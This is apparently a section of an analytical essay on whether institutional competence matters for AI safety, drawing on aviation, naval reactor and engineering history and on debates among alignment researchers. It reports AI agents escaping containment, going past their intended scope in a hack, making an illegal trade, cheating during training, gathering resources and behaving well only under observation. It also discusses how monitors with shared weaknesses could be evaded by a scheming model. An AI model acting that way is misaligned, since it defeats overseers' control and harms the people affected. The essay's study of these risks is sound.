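Flying became about 39 times safer between the first period and the last, even though the last includes both MAX crashes. New technology accounts for much of the improvement, including better engines, flight simulators and alarms that warn pilots they are about to hit the ground. But institutions found out which problems to fix. Independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, and regulators can require every airline to make the same repair. Since 1976 American pilots have also been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA,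 with some protection from punishment. Nobody has cleanly separated the contributions of technology and institutions, and it may be impossible to do so, because investigators' findings led to many of the inventions.

This method of learning needs an enormous number of trials. In 2019 airlines made about 100,000 flights a day, so even very rare faults eventually showed up. Each crash killed at most a few hundred people while the industry corrected the fault.

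### Reactors at sea

The US Navy has run nuclear reactors at sea since 1955, when the submarine Nautilus first sailed under nuclear power. Its reactors have run for a combined total of more than 7,000 years, and it reports no reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme until 1982, controlled design, training and inspection, and interviewed officers himself before accepting them.

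The programme also acted on bad results. Its second nuclear submarine, Seawolf, had a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. It was expected to perform better, but it leaked and was hard to repair, so Rickover had it replaced with a water-cooled one, a type the Navy already understood. The programme's director now serves an eight-year term, while OpenAI's Preparedness team had at least three leaders in under three years.

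The Navy's record of zero accidents in 7,000 reactor-years is impressive, but it is weaker statistical evidence than it looks. The world's nuclear power stations have had five well-known meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. At that rate, the Navy would have expected about 1.75 meltdowns and would have had a 17% chance of having none.

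The Soviet navy is a better comparison, since it used much of the same physics for the same purpose. Its submarine K-19 lost reactor coolant in 1961, and eight of the crew died of radiation sickness within weeks. A reactor explosion during refuelling killed ten people on another submarine in 1985. The Soviets also ran more reactors and tried riskier designs, but choosing a design and deciding how carefully to build it are partly institutional decisions.

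Even the US Navy applied the same care outside the reactor only after a disaster. The nuclear submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board, probably after a pipe burst. Tests before its last voyage had found that about 14% of the pipe joints examined were below standard, but the Navy let it sail without checking the rest. After the sinking, the Navy introduced strict certification of everything that keeps water out. It had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, which had not been fully certified.

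### Are some accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually fail badly however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody anticipated, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might interact, and one with 1,000 parts has 499,500, so engineers can't test every combination. Safety devices are additional parts, so they increase the number of possible interactions. Perrow concluded that societies should abandon the technologies that combine these properties with the potential for catastrophe, including nuclear power.

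High-reliability research began in the 1980s, when Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids that had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would suggest. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later identified five habits of people in these organisations: looking for small failures, distrusting simple explanations, paying attention to front-line work, preparing to recover from surprises, and letting whoever knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank. On a carrier, for instance, the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing.

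Both theories are hard to test. If a complex system has run safely for 40 years, a follower of Perrow can say that its accident hasn't happened yet. Perrow's followers need to specify in advance which systems the theory covers and roughly how often they should fail. A long record of failures well below that rate would then count against the theory. High-reliability theory is hard to test because its researchers picked organisations that already had good records. Evidence would count against it if organisations with all five habits had as many disasters as similar ones without them, or if a disaster came from an interaction that none of the habits could have caught.

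Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, where a valve stuck open, a light misled the operators into thinking it had closed, and they cut off cooling water the reactor needed. But the official inquiry found that operators at another plant had made a similar mistake in 1977. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had urged the company to send out new instructions, but it hadn't. The accident was therefore more foreseeable than Perrow's theory requires. Perrow didn't count the Challenger disaster as a normal accident, since it began with a part that people knew was bad.

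The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and his conclusion was closer to Perrow's. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force pointed extra radars at Cuba for earlier warning. This safety measure created a new danger when one of the crews falsely reported a missile heading for Florida, because someone was running a training tape just as a satellite appeared. On the other hand, no American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident.

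Most of the accidents above fit neither theory neatly, because somebody knew about the fault and the organisation didn't act. That favours the high-reliability view that habits matter, at least for technologies that engineers broadly understand. Perrow's description of complexity fits AI uncomfortably well. In the Hugging Face hack, the agents used a shared message board, an interaction that few people would have thought to test. Developers have more control over coupling. A company's system is more loosely coupled if the company can stop a training run within seconds and doesn't let one AI's output start the next job automatically.

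### Nobody can write the specification

Joshua Achiam, the former head of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, argued on Twitter in 2021 that AI would be safe if developers adopted practices common in other engineering fields. He said people worried about extinction had rejected those practices, and called this one of the "dumbest mistakes" smart people had ever made. In 2022 he suggested a specification hundreds of pages long, with acceptable error rates for each use of an AI system.

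Steven Byrnes replied to him in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes studies the alignment of AGI, or human-level AI, and used to work at an engineering firm that built missile guidance systems and a sensor that had to work inside the Sun's outer atmosphere. Engineers there began by defining exactly what a device must do and in what conditions, then built a model that predicted its performance from the properties of its parts. They compared test measurements with the model's predictions, because a device that passes one test for reasons nobody predicted may fail the next. The firm supported this work with inspections, studies of near misses, and staff who took care when nobody was watching.

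The first step fails for a very capable AI. Byrnes imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because the business didn't exist. The AI would be valuable because it could work out things its developers couldn't write down.

One could specify only what the AI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes answers that a capable AI that follows prohibitions to the letter will find loopholes in any list of them. If it reliably follows the spirit of a rule, one line telling it not to do bad things is as good as 300 pages of rules. Either way, developers would need a deep understanding of what the AI is trying to do, which they lack.

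Byrnes still considers the older fields relevant, because powerful AIs will have to behave well the first time they could seize power, just as the solar sensor had to work the first time it reached the Sun. He sees the standard practices as the minimum for getting anything right on the first attempt, so he thinks researchers must find a version that applies to an AI's motives, even though nobody knows what it would look like.

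One commenter objected that AI companies already write long, growing specifications for how their chatbots should respond to requests for, say, medical advice. Another suggested making single, narrow steps 99.99% reliable. Byrnes compared this to testing a car on a dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. High reliability in familiar conditions doesn't guarantee it in new ones. De Havilland's test section, for example, survived 16,000 cycles, but it differed from the real planes in a way nobody had thought important.

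A third commenter recommended the methods of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, which specify the dangerous states a system must avoid and leave the rest of its behavior open. These methods seem more promising than Byrnes's reply about prohibitions would suggest, provided that developers apply them to the systems around the AI. Engineers can test a requirement such as "No training job may run for more than 35 seconds after an order to halt" thousands of times, but "The model must not want to escape" isn't precise enough to test this way. High-reliability engineering can therefore already improve monitoring and containment, which widen a developer's safety range, though it can't yet improve alignment itself.

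### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company in October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. He had drafted much of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信* (2026). He argued that OpenAI relies on trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as its systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

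Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that an ordinary human error "does not open a door to disaster" (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*). In three and a half years at OpenAI he never met a colleague with experience in aviation, nuclear or financial safety. He said AI companies don't know how to work this way, "but other people do" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

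One of his examples, the September escape that led OpenAI to pause, supports the point well. OpenAI's monitor was supposed to shut the model down automatically but only alerted staff. A nuclear plant would normally have a second, separate way to shut down. OpenAI responded to the essay by saying it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. That same week it shelved a launch of Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests, the kind of decision NASA's managers failed to make in 1986.

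Extra safety layers help much less if they share a weakness, as the scheming studies did in the earlier example. Suppose a developer has three monitors and each misses one escape in 100. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same escape only one time in a million. But if one escape in 1,000 uses a trick that fools all three, they miss about one in 1,000. The joint that failed on Challenger had two O-rings, but NASA had recognised in 1982 that the second might not work as a backup. AI adds a further difficulty, because a scheming model could deliberately look for the shared weakness.

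Robinson wants a new science of alignment, as well as good habits from other industries, before anyone builds a much more powerful model, because researchers can't yet fully define alignment. He and Byrnes therefore agree more than their starting points suggest.

### What AI developers can borrow now

Practices from the older industries depend on different things, and only some of those exist for AI.

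| Practice | What it needs | Usable for AI now? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking engineers' objections to the person who decides | Managers who will listen | Yes |
| Staying grounded until someone explains a failure | Willingness to lose time and money | Yes, if rivals allow it |
| Confidential reporting of near misses | Failures that people notice and survive | Yes, for today's failures |
| Independent layers of protection | Knowledge of how each layer fails | Partly, for containment |
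| Certifying a design against a specification | A mature science | Not for a model's motives |
| Learning from each disaster | Many trials, none of them fatal to everyone | Not for loss of control |

The first practice is the easiest to adopt, and its absence did the most damage at NASA and Boeing. An AI company could require, before solving any alignment problem, that every written objection from a safety researcher reach the person who approves the launch, along with the researcher's estimate of the risk. This rule would have helped little with the Comet, because nobody had an objection to send.

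Competition makes several of the other practices harder. A commenter on Byrnes's post who had worked on large computer systems said that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement requires sacrificing far more money, features and speed than the last. The Navy could accept this because Congress funded it and no rival company could take its customers. Airlines could accept it because regulators imposed roughly the same burden on all of them. If only one frontier developer works to a nuclear standard, its rivals don't share the burden, and it may have less time for the science that certification would need.

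## Does competence matter more than the difficulty of the problem?

Managers at NASA and Boeing overlooked faults that their own engineers had noticed, so better institutions would probably have prevented the resulting accidents. Better institutions would change little with AI if alignment were so easy that even careless companies managed it, or so hard that even careful ones failed.

Whether competence matters more than difficulty depends heavily on the cases where alignment is neither easy nor hard. As a hypothetical example, suppose alignment may be easy, moderately difficult or hard, and institutions may be weak or strong.

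| Difficulty | Probability | Success with weak institutions | Success with strong institutions | Share of the overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 90% | 98% | 2.4 points |
| Middling | 50% | 30% | 80% | 25 points |
| Hard | 20% | 2% | 15% | 2.6 points |

The last column shows each row's improvement multiplied by that row's probability. Strong institutions raise the overall chance of success from 42% to 72%, and 25 of those 30 percentage points come from the middling case.

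Difficulty still affects the outcome more than competence does. Weak institutions succeed 90% of the time if alignment is easy and 2% if it is hard, a difference of 88 percentage points. Replacing weak institutions with strong ones adds at most 50 points. Difficulty is therefore more useful than competence for predicting the outcome. But nobody can choose how hard alignment is, as Carlsmith's model reflects, so anyone who wants better odds has to improve the response.

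The gain from strong institutions changes a lot with beliefs about difficulty:

| Belief | Easy | Middling | Hard | Weak institutions succeed | Strong institutions succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly easy | 85% | 10% | 5% | 80% | 92% |
| Mostly middling | 10% | 80% | 10% | 33% | 75% |
| Mostly hard | 2% | 8% | 90% | 6% | 22% |

In the first row, the optimist's chance of success rises by only 12 points, but the chance of failure falls from 20% to 8%, a bigger proportional cut than in the original example. An optimist who thinks institutional competence matters little has to believe that weak institutions almost never fail at easy problems. OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o even though its researchers already knew to worry about sycophancy, which suggests that such failures sometimes happen.

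About three quarters of the pessimist's gain comes from the hard case, where strong institutions raise the chance of success from 2% to 15%. If they raised it to 3% instead, the pessimist's overall chance would rise from 6% to just 11%.

### Multiplying the odds

Yudkowsky described the general pattern in 2017 in a dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a security expert called Coral explains that extra effort often multiplies a project's odds of success instead of adding a fixed number of percentage points:

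new odds = k × old odds

Good advice might improve a project's odds fivefold, from 1,000,000 to 1 against to 200,000 to 1 against. With k = 5, a project with a 15% chance of success would rise to 47%, and one with a 50% chance would rise to 83%. A project at 95% has little room to improve and would rise only to 99%. The invented example roughly follows this rule, since strong institutions multiply the odds of success by about five if alignment is easy and about nine otherwise.

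People who disagree about competence may therefore disagree about where the world starts on this curve or about the size of k. Coral is pessimistic about both. To get security, a software company needs someone with the right skills near the top, and it should expect development to take at least two years longer or 50% longer, whichever is less. Giving an outside expert a little influence over an unworried founder isn't enough. By this standard, a company that hires more safety researchers but keeps its old leadership and deadlines hasn't increased k by much.

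### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt has given numerical estimates of how much effort matters. His plans, published in October 2025, are labeled A to E in order of how much political will they require.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | Spend ten years on safety while AI advances slowly |
| B | The US government | Secure one to three years for focused safety work |
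| C | A leading AI company | Use its lead of two to nine months, then hand work over to AIs quickly and perhaps messily |
| D | A small team in a company with little wider support | Use limited computing power to get safety research out of the AIs and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | Try to create more political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The Transformer article *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Greenblatt as writing that "risk is very elastic to how much people try".

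These estimates rest on a strong assumption about how hard alignment is. Suppose, as a simplification, that the difficulty of alignment determines whether each plan works, and that more effort never makes things worse. Greenblatt's figures then imply a 25% chance that alignment is so easy that even Plan E succeeds, and a 7% chance that it is so hard that even Plan A fails. In the remaining 68%, the outcome depends on how much effort is made. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible or nearly automatic would reject that 68% regardless of the details of the plans.

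So the estimates reflect one researcher's judgment about the difficulty of alignment as much as about institutions, and there is no track record to check them against. They also compare ten years of international effort with almost none, a much bigger difference than a single company or government could make.

The comparison could also understate the value of effort. Governments are most likely to cooperate after a frightening accident, and such accidents are more likely if alignment is hard. Alignment may therefore be harder, on average, in worlds that reach Plan A than in worlds that stay at Plan E.

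Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D rather than Plan A. Plans C and D depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. His recommendation makes sense if those plans are much easier to bring about. A 1 in 1,000 chance of moving the world from Plan E to Plan A would cut the expected risk by about 0.07 percentage points, while a 1 in 50 chance of a smaller change, worth 20 points, would cut it by 0.4. The alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* is also written for a Plan C scenario, according to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*.

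### Yudkowsky's technical obstacle

In an online chat in September 2021, Yudkowsky said his outlook was grim mainly for technical rather than social reasons. Even if the leading project were well run, he expected a rival to catch up within three months to two years. Before then, the leader would have to align an AI powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and he thought this was too hard to do in that time.

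Another participant objected that this was really a failure to coordinate, since humanity could agree not to build the dangerous system. Yudkowsky replied that he was considering only remotely plausible levels of coordination. He agreed that a perfectly coordinated world could save itself, but he didn't believe any achievable improvement in this world's institutions would be enough. He also saw little value in delay if everyone died at the end.

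Yudkowsky remains as pessimistic as before about the technical problem. In *The Problem*, an essay he co-wrote, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. But Yudkowsky now proposes an institutional remedy. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, from April 2026, he calls for a treaty that would confine specialised AI chips to a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons because both feared nuclear war. He was also pleasantly surprised when politicians planning a national ban on new data centres responded to his criticism by adding limits on chip exports.

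Yudkowsky argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people. He told the New York Times that any result other than an effective treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn as they call for global AI shutdown*.

This makes institutions far more important than his 2021 answer suggests. The pessimist in the earlier example thinks there is a 90% chance that alignment is hard. Suppose that, in that case, strong institutions could hold a worldwide ban long enough to avoid disaster 60% of the time, instead of 15%. The pessimist's estimate of the overall chance of success would then rise from 6% with weak institutions to 62% with strong ones, a bigger gain than in any of the earlier examples. Someone can therefore think both that competence hardly helps companies align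 a superintelligence and that humanity's survival depends on the competence of governments.

Yudkowsky makes his best argument about companies in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026). Some projects allow only one attempt, and adding a way to fix mistakes doesn't change that, because it can fail too. NASA built its Viking 1 lander so that engineers could send it new software on Mars. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no more updates.

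NASA lost another probe, the Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Fuel had probably leaked inside it during 11 months in space and then exploded. The engineers knew the relevant physics, had learned from earlier probes and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but no test on Earth reproduced the whole journey. Yudkowsky considers these engineers far more professional than anyone running an AI company. He adds that professionalism isn't enough for every project to succeed. NASA's best people in the 1970s, for example, could not have come close to making a virus that stopped ageing.

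The examples support the importance of competence more than they support Yudkowsky's conclusion. Viking 1 worked on Mars for six years before the fatal update, and Yudkowsky himself says that space probes would hardly ever succeed without extreme care. The examples show that good institutions matter a great deal when a project is difficult, allows one attempt and rests on a mature science. His pessimism about AI companies also depends on the claim that alignment is more like the virus than the probe. A December 2025 Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Soares, called its central thesis unproven because it depends on open questions.

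### Karnofsky on muddling through

Holden Karnofsky thinks luck could be enough for humanity to avoid an AI takeover. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he put the chance of avoiding one above 10%, even if the AI safety field stopped growing and produced no very surprising insights.

His story begins with AIs that are about as capable as people and turn out to be fairly easy to align. A model trained on huge amounts of human writing already has the concept of doing what a supervisor intends, so a little more training might make it behave that way. Companies would also have ordinary commercial reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits, to look for dangerous behaviour. They could train some AIs to argue that other AIs were dangerous, and have people check a random sample of the arguments.

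Those aligned AIs could then do an enormous amount of safety work. They might find a cheap alignment method that keeps working on stronger systems, demonstrate the danger clearly enough that governments act, or fix enough software flaws that companies could contain even a very capable AI. Any of these could leave misaligned AIs heavily outnumbered, which Karnofsky thinks would be a good position, though disaster would still be possible.

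Karnofsky admits it is easy to think of ways this could fail. AIs might go from human level to far beyond it within months, leaving little time for the second stage. It might be very hard to build a human-level AI that doesn't have dangerous ambitions of its own. Or a few misaligned AIs could cause a catastrophe even when outnumbered. He finds each plausible but less than 50% likely.

One condition Karnofsky found encouraging was that the most capable models in 2023 had received very little reinforcement learning, so they had few chances to learn that deceiving a supervisor earns a reward. He guessed that the situation would get worse, and developers have since made reinforcement learning a major part of training.

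Karnofsky thinks a poor effort could succeed, but he also believes the world is on the steep part of Yudkowsky's curve, where every improvement helps. His follow-up, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, recommends alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies, and better protection against theft. (He discloses that his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, which could affect his view of careful AI companies.) Karnofsky calls this a playbook because each measure can help even if people neglect the others, whereas what he calls a plan needs several things to go right.

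If each of the four measures has an independent 20% chance of working, the chance of success is 59% when any one of them is enough and 0.16% when all four have to work. Raising one measure from 20% to 60% would add about 20 percentage points in the first case and less than half a point in the second.

The playbook seems more accurate for today's systems. OpenAI's training failed to stop an agent from escaping in September 2026, but its monitoring caught the escape within minutes. If a superintelligence could disable the monitoring, the safeguards would depend on one another, which would be closer to the second case.

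### The case that alignment is easy

In November 2025 Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former researcher at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, argued in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* that "the tools we have now will probably suffice". A month later he quit his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work.

The older theory of misalignment predicted that a model under heavy pressure to score well would come to value the score, or something related to it, instead of what its developers wanted. Garriga-Alonso argues that developers applied more and more of this pressure and mostly got models that were better at doing what developers intended. He offers several kinds of evidence:

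- In one well-known experiment, an AI trading agent under pressure from its managers made an illegal trade. Garriga-Alonso thinks the agent had correctly guessed what they wanted. He cites a finding that instructions strongly discouraging such behaviour reduced it to nearly 0%, while instructions encouraging it raised it to nearly 100%.
- Cundy and Gleave trained a simple detector to recognise lying from a model's internal activity, then rewarded the model for passing the detector. Lies fell from 25% to 5%. The model could have learned to fool the detector, which the researchers never updated during training, but it apparently didn't.
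- Models cheated less during training than he had expected, and each new release seemed to cheat less than the last.
- Researchers could read the models' reasoning and had never seen one scheming to take over the world, although the models weren't yet good at hiding their thoughts.

He also expects progress to be gradual enough for developers to correct their mistakes, using each aligned model to help supervise the next.

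Jan Leike, who joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, gave some support to this view in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). In 2025, early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning had worried him so much that he wrote an internal memo. Six months of fairly simple work then produced large improvements. For example, Anthropic added some training examples and rewards to discourage blackmail and similar behaviour, and the rate of such behaviour in its tests fell to about zero and stayed there. The company also removed a set of training data that had made one model especially likely to notice when it was being tested. Afterwards that model noticed tests less often and was also better aligned, which is some evidence that it wasn't behaving well only because it recognised the tests.

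Other researchers have become more optimistic too. Transformer reports that in January David Dalrymple, a programme director at ARIA, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. A 5% chance of extinction is still a terrible risk.

The events of summer 2026 count against the strongest version of this case. Garriga-Alonso explained the illegal trade by saying that the model thought its managers wanted it. But in the Hugging Face hack, an agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and carried on. In later experiments, explicit warnings against cheating reduced it but didn't eliminate it. An optimist can fairly answer that the agents caused limited harm, that investigators could read their reasoning, and that some of the newest models cheat very little. Developers did learn from their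 mistakes, as Garriga-Alonso predicted, but they had to stop training and change how they worked to do so, which alignment by default would not seem to require.

Even if the technical problem is easy, companies might not solve it. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said in December 2025 that safe AI was possible but that companies wouldn't build it without regulation. He thinks they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks society accepts from things like nuclear reactors.

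### Why current success proves little

Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, agrees that current models are fairly well aligned. His *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) argues that this is weak evidence about much more capable ones. He uses a scale by his colleague Chris Olah, on which alignment could be trivial, or as hard as building a steam engine, the Apollo moon programme, or solving P versus NP, a notoriously difficult question in computer science. If developers only need to train away faults that people can easily detect, alignment is at the steam-engine level or below. Hubinger thinks companies should manage that and would find failure "particularly embarrassing". But he sees little evidence to rule out the Apollo level.

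Apollo is an apt name for the middling case, because the moon landing needed both difficult science and a very capable institution.

Hubinger's main reason is that people can still check what models do. They can read a transcript, find the fault and train it away. Once a model's work is too complex for people to judge, they can no longer correct it this way. Leike makes the same point and says his team made little progress in 2025 on supervising hard tasks with no clear right answer. Greenblatt found that methods for supervising stronger AIs had worked better than he expected, but he expects a lot to break once models are far beyond human ability. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, said in a June 2026 interview that the companies' plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will keep working when models reach that point.

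An example with invented figures shows why these researchers can accept the optimists' evidence and stay worried. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that today's methods would work on today's models 90% of the time if it is easy and 70% of the time if it is hard. Seeing them work should raise the chance that alignment is easy from 50% to only 56%. Now suppose the same methods would work on clearly superhuman models 90% of the time if alignment is easy and 10% if it is hard. Seeing that would raise the chance to 90%, but nobody can make this second observation without first building a superhuman model.

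### Which observations would separate these views?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer a testable theory. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company whose critics accuse it of helping to destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute. One reply, in the forum discussion *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, is that an AI may not rebel until it knows it can succeed. That could well be true, but it means that good behaviour by weaker models can't be evidence against the theory, so their bad behaviour shouldn't be treated as strong evidence for it.

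Researchers can still look for evidence before it is too late. They could apply the same alignment method to a series of increasingly capable models, using tasks that are equally hard for each model. Garriga-Alonso's view would gain support if failures stayed rare, and Hubinger's would gain support if the method worked on five models and then suddenly stopped working on the sixth.

They can also deliberately train a model to have a hidden fault and see whether another team can find it. Hubinger favours these "model organisms" because the people who planted the fault know what it is even when the model's behaviour looks perfect. If teams keep finding planted faults as models get smarter, we have more reason to trust their verdict on a model whose faults nobody knows. Tools that read a model's internal activity would be especially informative if they revealed a model that behaved well only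 while it thought someone was watching.

The most important test may be reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, such as running a business for a year. This training rewards a model for gaining money and influence and for avoiding shutdown. In early 2024 Hubinger estimated a 20–25% chance that it would lead to catastrophic misalignment, the highest probability he gave any of his three main worries. In late 2025 he thought developers had barely begun it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes the agents of summer 2026 working together to acquire resources and internet access. That resembles what Hubinger fears, but an agent may seek resources only to finish its current task. Agents that kept gathering resources after the task was over would be much stronger evidence of long-term goals.

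Repeated attempts to fix misalignment can also provide evidence about how hard the problem is. Anthropic researchers have proposed auditing a model during training, then returning to an earlier point and trying again if they find signs of misalignment. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change their plans and explain why alignment seems intractable. This would be a better test if the company decided beforehand how many failures would trigger that response, since a team with a launch date could otherwise keep trying.

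None of these tests directly measures the value of competence, which would require comparing equally capable models from developers that put very different amounts of effort into alignment. The large differences in cheating that Gray Swan found suggest that effort matters for current models, although the models also differ in size and age. If the careful developers keep their advantage as models improve, alignment is probably in the middling range of difficulty. If the gap disappears because every developer's models behave well under hard tests, the optimists are probably right. If it disappears because even the most careful developers fail, the case for Yudkowsky's ban becomes much stronger.

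## Can technical alignment be separated from governance?

The answer depends on what "separated" means. Someone who asks this could have any of three questions in mind:

- Can researchers state and answer an alignment question without knowing anything about institutions?
- Can researchers make progress whatever institutions do?
- If researchers solved the technical problem, would that be enough for a safe outcome?

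The answers can differ, as they did for car safety. In 1959 Volvo began selling cars with the modern three-point seat belt. How much a belt reduces the force on a driver's chest is a matter of physics and is the same in every country. Volvo developed the belt before any law required it, although someone at the company had to agree to pay for the work. But in 1983 only about 14% of Americans wore seat belts. New York passed the first state law requiring their use in 1984, and about 90% of Americans now wear them.

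Some alignment results hold regardless of what companies or governments do. Großmann cites a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues about proxy rewards, which are measurable stand-ins for what a developer wants, such as user ratings in place of honest help. According to the theorem, training a model to score better on a proxy can make it worse at the real goal unless strong conditions hold. Researchers need little more than a salary and time to think to prove such a result, but it doesn't make anyone safer until a developer changes how it trains models because of it.

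Researchers need an institution's help to answer other, equally technical questions, such as how much a developer's internal models are already speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on private evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. To help it judge that evidence, METR had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, which other outsiders did not have.

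Institutions also affect whether people have good reason to trust a system. A commenter on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, an Alignment Forum post, imagines a metal rod that meets a safety standard for car parts. Without the standard, the same rod would make the car just as safe, but the commenter thinks using it would be foolish. Drivers have good reason to trust the rod because people wrote a standard and tested the rod against it.

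### The case for keeping them apart

Few people are good at both proving theorems about neural networks and persuading legislators, so it makes sense for most people to specialise. Technical work can also advance before people agree on who should regulate AI, as it did when automated researchers built from Claude Opus 4.8 found better methods for ten known failures.

Technical results also hold no matter who uses them. Großmann lists several about checking AI systems. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of networks built from max(x, 0) units is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Alfonseca and colleagues showed in 2021 that no program can decide in every case whether a sufficiently general AI's next action will cause harm. These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out checking a particular system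 for a particular fault. But even the best-run company could not, in general, comply with a law that required developers to prove their AI would never cause harm.

Research can also lose people's trust when it is mixed with politics. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes two entrenched camps, one that fears superintelligence and one that is more sceptical of catastrophic risk. The second came together in 2024, especially during the debate over a California AI safety bill. The camps sometimes want opposite policies. For example, encouraging open-source AI could help society withstand human attackers, but it could also make a superintelligence harder to contain.

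A reliable detector for deceptive models would help both camps, since Narayanan and Kapoor also consider deception an important engineering problem. If the detector's inventors present it as an argument for one camp's bill, the other camp has a reason to doubt that it works.

This is a practical concern because some people want the same donors to pay for research and campaigning. The Counterfactual proposes using AI safety money to fund super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited amounts on US elections), national advertising, and a coalition of people angry about surveillance, job losses and pollution from data centres. If that campaign attacked a senator, the senator would probably distrust even a sound safety test from a research group with the same donors.

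### Is safety a property of a model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that people usually can't judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how someone will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text might only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment, which is harmless in itself because the malicious content is in the attachment, and the model that wrote the email has no access to that. A developer could prevent its model from writing phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

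Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim more than their title suggests. It is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. They also grant exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make whatever the context. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides are fairly close, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't think aligning models is useless.

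A model that writes a phishing email for a criminal is doing what its user wants, so the example shows that a faithful model can still cause harm. It doesn't show that researchers need to know about institutions to study whether a model is faithful. The example also doesn't fit the Hugging Face hack, where one agent had the relevant context and went ahead anyway.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to misalignment, where they also expect the main defences to lie outside the model. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it steals them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with something important. This approach works for AIs that fail visibly, but less well for a model that recognises a test and behaves until the test is over. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that developers can examine a model's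 internals and use other AIs to detect deception.

Moving the defences out of the model also makes society depend more on competent institutions. Kapoor and Narayanan say so in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), where they recommend "resilience", society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Schools, hospitals and power grids would need help to find flaws in their software, and companies that make synthetic DNA would need to screen orders better. The government would have to pass laws, provide money, coordinate its agencies and spread warnings quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government isn't known for doing this well. They still prefer resilience to restricting AI companies, because a restriction can fail all at once if someone finds a cheap way to train dangerous models.

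### Accidents in which every part works

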